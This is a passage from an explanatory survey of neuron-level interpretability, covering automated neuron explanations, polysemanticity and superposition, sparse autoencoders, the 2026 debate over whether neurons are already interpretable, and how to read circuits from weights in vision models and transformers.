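Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, moved the approach to text and added a test of prediction. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. The procedure has three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 sees passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
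2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some new passages, without the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 1, and the simulation predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.98, although the third prediction is twice the true value and the fourth misses a weak response.

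OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues later counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, but its explanations were still worse than those written by people.

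As OpenAI expected, more capable explainer models produced explanations that scored higher on average. But some neurons may have no accurate short explanation for any explainer to find, because they respond to many unrelated things or to something people have no word for.

### Testing the best explanations

The 0.8 threshold also has a problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured precision and recall for a random 300 of the 1,700 high-scoring explanations. Precision is the share of strings fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of strings activating the neuron that fit the explanation.

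To measure precision, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, which they checked by hand. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether each one fitted the explanation.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. So the neurons did not activate on about a third of the strings that fit their explanations, and half of the strings that activated them did not fit. For example, GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about shopping, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

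The explanations did contain information about their neurons, since explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall. The test was also strict in that it counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one.

Huang and colleagues suggest that an explanation can score above 0.8 and still do so badly here because of the passages used for scoring, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation is wrong, but the score will drop only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.05%. EleutherAI, an AI research group, makes a similar criticism using a feature that fires on "stop" after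 "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but it covers everything that activates the feature, and simulation scoring favours such explanations.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped find neurons that affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, then copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers grouped neurons by concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, and tested each group this way. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than random neurons; numbers were the exception. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. But even this method needed hundreds of neurons, and they found no task where changing a single neuron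 was enough.

Some explanations are also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of those in the dataset contain the words "related to". For example, "pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

### What the highest activations leave out

Most of these methods describe only a neuron's strongest responses. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect those responses account for. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, to zero in turn. For every validation image, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of error that also depends on the network's confidence). They then ranked the images by how strongly each activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction.

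| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images, as in MILAN) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image, so looking at the top images first is reasonable. But these images are so few that a description based on them leaves out more than 98% of the neuron's effect.

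A unit's weaker activations sometimes have the same cause as its strong ones, but not always. La Rosa and colleagues sorted the activations of ResNet-18's units into five ranges and searched for a formula to describe each range. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found when looking only at the strongest activations. Part of the difference comes from a stricter criterion, because a unit counted as polysemantic unless its labels were related across all five ranges. In the lowest range, 93% of units had the same kind of default colour label as an untrained network. La Rosa and colleagues describe their figures as subjective and only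 indicative.

Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P(concept) is the probability that the concept is present in the image, and the weights are fitted to the neuron's activations on the whole range of images. The concepts can come from the dataset's labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The program adds concepts only while they improve the prediction, up to ten per neuron.

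One neuron's explanation starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a 0.9 probability of containing a ski, 0.1 of a sled and none of a snowmobile, these terms contribute 2.34 + 0.20 = 2.54 to the prediction. The same neuron also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations, which labels taken from its top images leave out.

To compare methods, they had a second SigLIP model predict each neuron's activations on 10,000 new images from the neuron's description, and they scored the predictions in two ways. The first score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, as in the work on GPT-2. For the second, they ran the network with the predicted activations in place of the real ones and measured how closely the network's loss matched the original. On this second score, a perfect prediction gets 1, and always predicting the neuron's average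 gets 0. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by the same researchers, uses CLIP to match a neuron's top images with words.

| Method | Correlation | Score when the prediction replaces the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Using SigLIP models both to write and to test the explanations could favour the last method, but it still led when the test model came from another family. In the second column of scores, even the best descriptions recover only about 7% of the difference between the real neuron and a constant, so they are still a poor substitute for the neuron in the network.

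### Neurons that signal an absence

All the names so far, apart from formulas with a NOT, describe what has to be in the image for the neuron to fire. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that fire more strongly when something is absent. By the paper's definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation.

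Such a neuron needs a negative weight from whatever detects the unwanted concept, and another input that activates it. Suppose a neuron that helps recognize Irish setters has a weight of 1 on a setter's coat and −0.8 on a spaniel's snout. Its activation is 1 with the coat alone and 0.2 with both. Its top images would all show setters, and they wouldn't reveal the effect of the snout, because images with spaniel snouts rank low.

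Hesse and colleagues therefore looked for the image patches that activate each neuron least. They took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a network's final layers and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random one and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the figures were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24.

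Some decrease is unsurprising, since the experimenters chose patches that go with low activations. The comparison with random patches shows that the suppression carries over to other images, but not that each patch contains one nameable concept. Among the neurons they examined more closely, neurons commonly responded to one breed of dog and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. The experimenters gave these cases as examples and did not count how many neurons fit the pattern.

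Logical labels with a NOT do not capture this kind of suppression. Mu and Andreas labelled one unit "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The label means that the unit's active region tended not to overlap with blue areas in their dataset. It does not show that blue suppresses the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts that followed a NOT in such formulas, the average activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same neurons.

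Overlooking how a model uses the absence of a feature can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They used an existing training method that discourages a model from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, but the model still treated the lack of a patch as evidence of cancer. When they put patches beside malignant lesions, it classified only 17% of them correctly. Penalizing reliance on both the presence and the absence of the patch raised this to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy reached 81%, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data.

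### Descriptions in 2026

Recent methods use a language model to propose descriptions of a neuron's concept, then check them against the neuron. *LINE* (2026) does this for vision models over repeated rounds. Checking matters because a plausible description can score poorly. For one neuron, the best description was "hen", with an activation score of 1.48, followed by "feather boa" with 1.36. "Feathers", the summary of what the descriptions had in common, scored only 0.26, though many people would also have guessed it.

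*LINE* compares its results with older methods' using a measure from *CoSy*. The measure is roughly the chance that an image of the named concept activates the neuron more than an unrelated image does. The name "hen" scored 0.96. Like the balanced accuracy of unit 150, this measure can be high even when most of the images that activate a neuron don't show the named concept.

Researchers increasingly use another model to judge descriptions of neurons in language models. In one test in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), the judge is given two competing descriptions of a neuron and a passage that strongly activates it, with the activations marked. It picks the more accurate description or declares a tie. The judge is told not to favour longer descriptions, but a description that covers several themes can win if just one of them fits the passage. Since every passage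 in this test activates the neuron, the test doesn't penalise a description for including themes that never activate it. A description could win many comparisons and still have the low precision that Huang and colleagues found in 2023.

Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron does not explain how its activation affects the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore treats automated descriptions as a complement to tracing how neurons affect one another and the output.

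## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons seem to respond to two or three unrelated things, although programs that name neurons assume that each responds to only one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two examples from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Neuron 1929 activated strongly on lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 1506 activated on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

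Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines polysemanticity as a strong response to several concepts that appear unrelated to humans. Under this definition, the neuron may be the wrong unit of meaning, or the concepts may have something in common that people have missed.

### Patterns over many neurons

Back-propagation does not require one neuron per concept. In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many things. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can form 1,024 patterns, whereas they could distinguish only ten things if each neuron stood for one. Hinton's family-tree network had to use a distributed code for people because it encoded 24 of them with six hidden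 units.

A neuron in a distributed code can still have a clear meaning. A hidden unit that is active for twelve people may represent "English". It would be polysemantic only if those people had nothing in common.

In the same year, Paul Smolensky asked how describing a network in terms of neurons relates to describing it in terms of concepts. He treated a layer's activations as a point in a space. The neurons supply one set of axes for that space, and the concepts may supply another. The two descriptions are equivalent if the network is linear, but not if its neurons apply nonlinear functions, as they do in every deep network.

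### Random directions and rotated neurons

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Using networks trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, they collected the held-out images that most activated a neuron. They then chose a random direction, meaning a random weight for every neuron in the layer, and collected the images with the highest weighted sum of activations. The images for random directions seemed to share a theme as often as the images for neurons. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations rather than in the individual units.

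They judged this by eye from a small number of examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues later got the same result for BERT using annotators and a control group of random sentences.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, in *Network Dissection*, the paper that introduced the method. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a later layer could undo it exactly. The rotated units matched far fewer concepts than the originals, though they should have matched as many if the meaning lay only in the space of activations. With partial rotations, the number of distinct concepts fell steadily as the rotation increased.

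The two results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. As with BERT's sentences, the most extreme images in almost any direction will look alike. Dissection is a harder test because a unit's active region has to overlap with one labelled concept across the whole dataset. The rotation test shows that the neurons' own directions are better than random ones, but not that they are the best available.

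The neurons' directions might be special because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums 3 and −1. The ReLU leaves 3 and 0. If we describe the same pair of sums using axes turned by 45 degrees, the coordinates become 1.41 and −2.83, and the ReLU leaves 1.41 and 0. Turned back to the original axes, that is 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 0. So the choice of axes changes what the layer computes, and a layer can cut off one feature without disturbing another only if the two lie along different neurons. Researchers call a set of axes that is special in this way a privileged basis.

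Unlike MLP activations, the outputs that the MLP writes back into the token's list have no privileged basis, because no function acts on them one by one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that this is why circuits built from MLP activations are about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes, however, that nonlinear functions only partly concentrate meaning in single neurons, and some neurons remain polysemantic.

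### Superposition

A shortage of neurons could instead lead one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the most important ones. When each feature was rarely active, the networks kept more features than they had numbers to store them in.

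The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of two arrows, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, measures how much they overlap. It is −1/2 for every pair here. The stored point for a set of active features is the sum of their arrows. The value read back for a feature is the ReLU of the dot product of its arrow with the stored point.

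| Active features | Stored point | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | Readout after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two, each is read out at half strength. With three, the arrows cancel and none of the features is recovered.

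Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always read feature 3 as zero, which has an expected squared error of p. In the triangle, exactly two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), at a cost of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and all three are active with probability p³, at a cost of 3. The expected error is therefore

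½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for the separate dimensions. The triangle is better whenever p is below about 0.46. Most things a network might represent, such as a particular dog breed or surname, are far rarer than that.

If the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons, neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The first has the value 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for features 2 and 3. The second has the value 0 for feature 1 and opposite values for features 2 and 3.

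However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Two features could lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of the two neurons that store them. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap and there are no more features than neurons. The toy models also show only that superposition can be useful, not how much of it large networks contain.

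### Looking for dedicated neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence in real language models. They used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have its own neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the feature is spread across several neurons. They tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

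Early layers seemed to combine small groups of polysemantic neurons. For example, several neurons each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their sum picked out "social security" much more clearly than any one of them did. Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to broader context, such as the language of the text. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features showed no such trend. These results, like all probing results, are correlational.

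A 2024 follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether the same neurons appear in models trained from different random starts. Gurnee and colleagues compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five such models, using 100 million tokens of text. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its best matches in the other models was more than 0.5 above a baseline of randomly rotated neurons. Only 1% to 5% of neurons passed, and these usually had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter, a position in the text or a topic.

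This leaves at least 95% of neurons without a close counterpart, which fits the idea that networks split their features among neurons more or less arbitrarily. It also fits other explanations, such as that both networks have sensible neurons but divide the same subject differently. The first might have one neuron for cars, while the second has separate neurons for taxis and vans.

The neurons that recur across models may also change with model size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds that neurons with matches in other models become more selective than the rest as models grow. The overlap between features is also not entirely random. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) found that two small models shared counterintuitive patterns of interference, and that interventions based on these patterns predictably shifted the behaviour of much larger models.

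Polysemantic neurons are hard to count because a measure based on meaning can mistake a neuron that detects a single word form for one that responds to several unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to a dataset of words with several senses, like "bank". About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form, so the neuron may have been just detecting that word. This figure applies only to ambiguous words.

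### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, a researcher can try to recover the directions and study those instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second, smaller training run. It takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually several times longer than x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The offsets b and c are also learned. In the classic version, training minimizes

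‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes active features, so most of them stay at zero on any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features. A person rated the interpretability of neurons and features on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. Sparse autoencoders soon became the standard tool for language models.

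Their main weakness is that the result depends on the size of the dictionary. In the triangle example, when features 1 and 2 are both active, the stored point is (1/2, √3/2). A dictionary with the three true directions describes this point as 1 × w₁ + 1 × w₂, so the activations add up to 2. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, that direction could be (1/2, √3/2), and a single activation of 1 would describe the same point. This lowers the penalty, so training may produce a feature for the combination even though the data contain only three features.

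The features in real dictionaries also change with dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, in a small dictionary. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, including one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and if they are, there is no single correct list of features to find. In a related fault called absorption, a feature for words that begin with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" covers that case instead, which leaves unexplained gaps in the general feature.

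A larger dictionary of features does not fix every problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that 18% to 32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish senses of the same word, and the rate was nearly identical for dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features.

The reconstruction is also imperfect, and small errors can matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer with the reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to find the right conversion to computing power. Anyone who traces a computation through several layers has to accept such errors at each layer or carry them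 along as an extra term that nobody can interpret.

Neurons have none of these drawbacks, because they are already part of the model. This helps only if people can interpret them, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found neuron circuits as small as those made of autoencoder features. By late 2026, several researchers were asking whether the field had given up on neurons too early.

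### Cammarata's argument

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. He had helped establish the view he was challenging, having worked on *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that popularized the idea of polysemantic neurons, and on GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. He wrote the new piece at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents it as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

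For example, *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, presented the neuron for cats, foxes and cars as detecting unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks a pointed cat face and the front of a car share a V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. These responses are stronger evidence for the V-shape explanation than the cats and cars, because anyone can invent a common theme for images they have already seen, but the responses to flames and rounded shapes could have contradicted it.

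His second example is a circuit from the same article, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and his co-authors thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one pattern and then extends to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it an arbitrary mixture. In another case, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron responded to "pr", to web addresses encoded in base64 and to some Bengali text. Once decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

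The two explanations imply different effects of network size. If superposition causes the mixing, more unrelated things should share a neuron in a network with fewer neurons. Cammarata retrained the image classifier Inception V1 with newer architectural features, at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for different cars. He reports no size at which many unrelated things shared a neuron. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in an improved version with the same size and training data. He blames the apparent mess on the original design and weak tools.

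Cammarata has less evidence for language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B looked separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called "poles". It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and what they regard as one thing.

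The 2023 project found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, since the models and the criteria both changed. In a fairer comparison, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the remaining doubt is about what counts as "one main meaning".

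Nanda made this objection. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. A sufficiently abstract phrase can cover almost any set of images, so a label like "V-shape" needs the same tests of precision and recall that exposed flaws in the GPT-4 explanations in 2023.

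### Tests of the new claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by Goodfire in November, is a more quantitative study of another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons drove them and which later parts of the model used them. Most neurons had one group, or one that far outweighed the others. One neuron for Colorado also responded, rarely, to tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

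They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the other passages are random, and a description that is too broad could still pass. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is harder to do with a wrong description.

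In a third test, simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron. The best descriptions in Oikarinen and Weng's study of ResNet-50 scored only about 7% on a similar test. But Tigges and colleagues measured the 73% only where activations were strong, while Oikarinen and Weng used the whole range. Tigges and colleagues defend leaving out weak activations by showing that setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on every run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

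Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so the support for using neurons to interpret models does not come only from Goodfire.

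Whether the "John" neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several standards, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description, a single causal role, and a unit that cannot be divided further. The "John" neuron fails on coherent inputs but seems to have a single causal role. Part of the dispute over how many neurons are polysemantic comes from using different standards, and better measurements will not settle that part. Superposition is a more specific claim than polysemanticity, and the evidence against it is strongest for one family of image classifiers.

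Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praises both Goodfire studies but points out that interpretability research was meant to anticipate problems, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Tests on ordinary text give limited reassurance about such behaviour. A neuron's label can depend heavily on the data, as with the BERT neuron whose top sentences changed from song lyrics to historical dates.

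Nanda also worries that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee because neurons act in combination, Hindustan Times reports. Labeling every neuron accurately would not remove this problem. In his example, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

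## How neurons combine through their connections

One early way to study neurons in combination was to create a single image for two of them. *Feature Visualization* did this by running gradient ascent on both activations together. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, the objective is

(1 − t) × h₁(x) + t × h₂(x)

With t at ½, both neurons count equally. As t rises from 0 to 1, the images change from the first neuron's pattern into the second's. Images made separately may place their objects differently, so Olah and colleagues added a small term that rewards similar activations in earlier layers.

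These pictures show what an input looks like when it activates both neurons, but not whether anything in the network depends on the combination. Two filters in the same layer have no connection between them. A later neuron's weights determine whether it adds their activations, subtracts one from the other or ignores both, and the picture would look the same in each case.

### Reading the weights of an image classifier

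In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between neurons whose roles they thought they understood in Inception V1. Two filters are connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. These weights determine whether the earlier filter's pattern raises or lowers the later neuron's activation, and where the pattern has to be to do so.

For example, one neuron in the later half of the network detects cars. It has positive weights for window detectors in the upper part of its grid and wheel detectors in the lower part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these weights is 1, all the others are 0, and the neuron subtracts 1 from the sum before applying the ReLU. Windows above wheels give an output of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Windows alone give 0, and so does an upside-down car, because its wheels and windows are in the wrong places.

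The circuit for dog heads spans four layers. One pathway of neurons responds to heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway responds to heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights. A later neuron takes positive input from both, so it responds to a head facing either way.

A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let the final neuron compute

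ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

The result is 1 if only one of l and r is 1, and 0 if both are. So the effect of right-facing evidence (r) depends on how much left-facing evidence (l) there is, and listing their effects separately can't describe it. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since a neuron could have detected dogs from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also found more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.

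Each curve detector responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation is a 5×5 grid of weights, in which the positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore activates most when many short curved pieces lie along one larger curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. Curve detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

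### Where reading weights goes wrong

A weight is meaningful only if the neurons it connects are meaningful. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which Olah and colleagues saw as a serious obstacle.

Connections that run through an intermediate layer cause a different problem, because a common shortcut for measuring them can hide real effects. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe the shortcut in *Visualizing Weights*. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between. In the dog-head formula, l reaches the final neuron along two paths, with weights 1 × 1 and −1 × 1, which add up to 0. This suggests that left-facing evidence has no effect, although the formula's output goes from 0 to 1 when l does. Voss and colleagues found a real case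 in neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. Fine texture excites these neurons in one context and inhibits them in another, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights.

Each neuron also has many small weights. Researchers usually examine only the largest weights because the rest are too numerous. Voss and colleagues did not know how much the small weights contribute to the computation, and thought that polysemantic neurons might depend on them.

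### Writing the curve detectors by hand

A researcher who infers an algorithm from a network's weights can easily focus on the weights that fit the explanation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the curve detectors by building a network from it, setting the weights by hand instead of training them. They then showed synthetic curves to the handmade network and the trained one. The handmade curve neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but the handmade network was not robust to colour and texture.

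If the account had been badly wrong, the handmade neurons would probably not have responded to curves in this way, so the test supports the claim that the connections in the account are enough to detect curves. The test cannot show that the trained neurons use only those connections, and *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights into the curve detectors that nobody had explained.

Studying single neurons also gave an accurate but incomplete account of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the family already found in single neurons.

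### From one neuron to another in a transformer

Neurons in a transformer affect each other less directly, through a list of numbers kept for each token. Every layer adds its attention output and its MLP output to this list, so the list is a running sum of everything earlier layers have produced. Neurons take their input from the list and add their output to it.

Suppose neuron A has the activation a and the output weights d, with one weight for each entry in the list. It adds a × d to the list. If neuron B is in a later layer and has the input weights w, its weighted sum of the list includes

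a × (d · w)

from A. The dot product d · w therefore does the work of a single weight from A to B.

In Llama models, every neuron has two sets of input weights, called gate and up weights. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the formula. With g and u for the two sets and r for the token's list, the activation is

SiLU(g · r) × (u · r)

SiLU(z) is z × σ(z), where σ(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases, so SiLU behaves like a smooth version of ReLU. Neuron A now has two direct connections to B, d · g and d · u.

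For a list with only three entries, take d = (0.5, −1, 2), g = (1, 0, 0.5) and u = (0, −1, 1). Then d · g is 1.5 and d · u is 3. If A's activation is 2, it contributes 3 to B's gate sum and 6 to its up sum. These numbers still leave out much of what determines A's effect on B:

- Attention. The calculation applies only when A and B act on the same token. If A fires on "parents" and B fires several words later, attention has to carry the information between them, and d · w does not describe that step.
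- Normalization. Before each MLP, the model divides the list by a measure of its overall size. If that is 10, A's contributions shrink to 0.3 and 0.6. The divisor depends on everything in the list.
- The rest of the input. If nothing else contributes to B, its activation is SiLU(0.3) × 0.6, or about 0.10. If other parts of the model lower the gate sum by 3, it becomes SiLU(−2.7) × 0.6, or about −0.10. In both cases B's activation would be 0 without A, so the same weights raise B on one input and lower it on the other.

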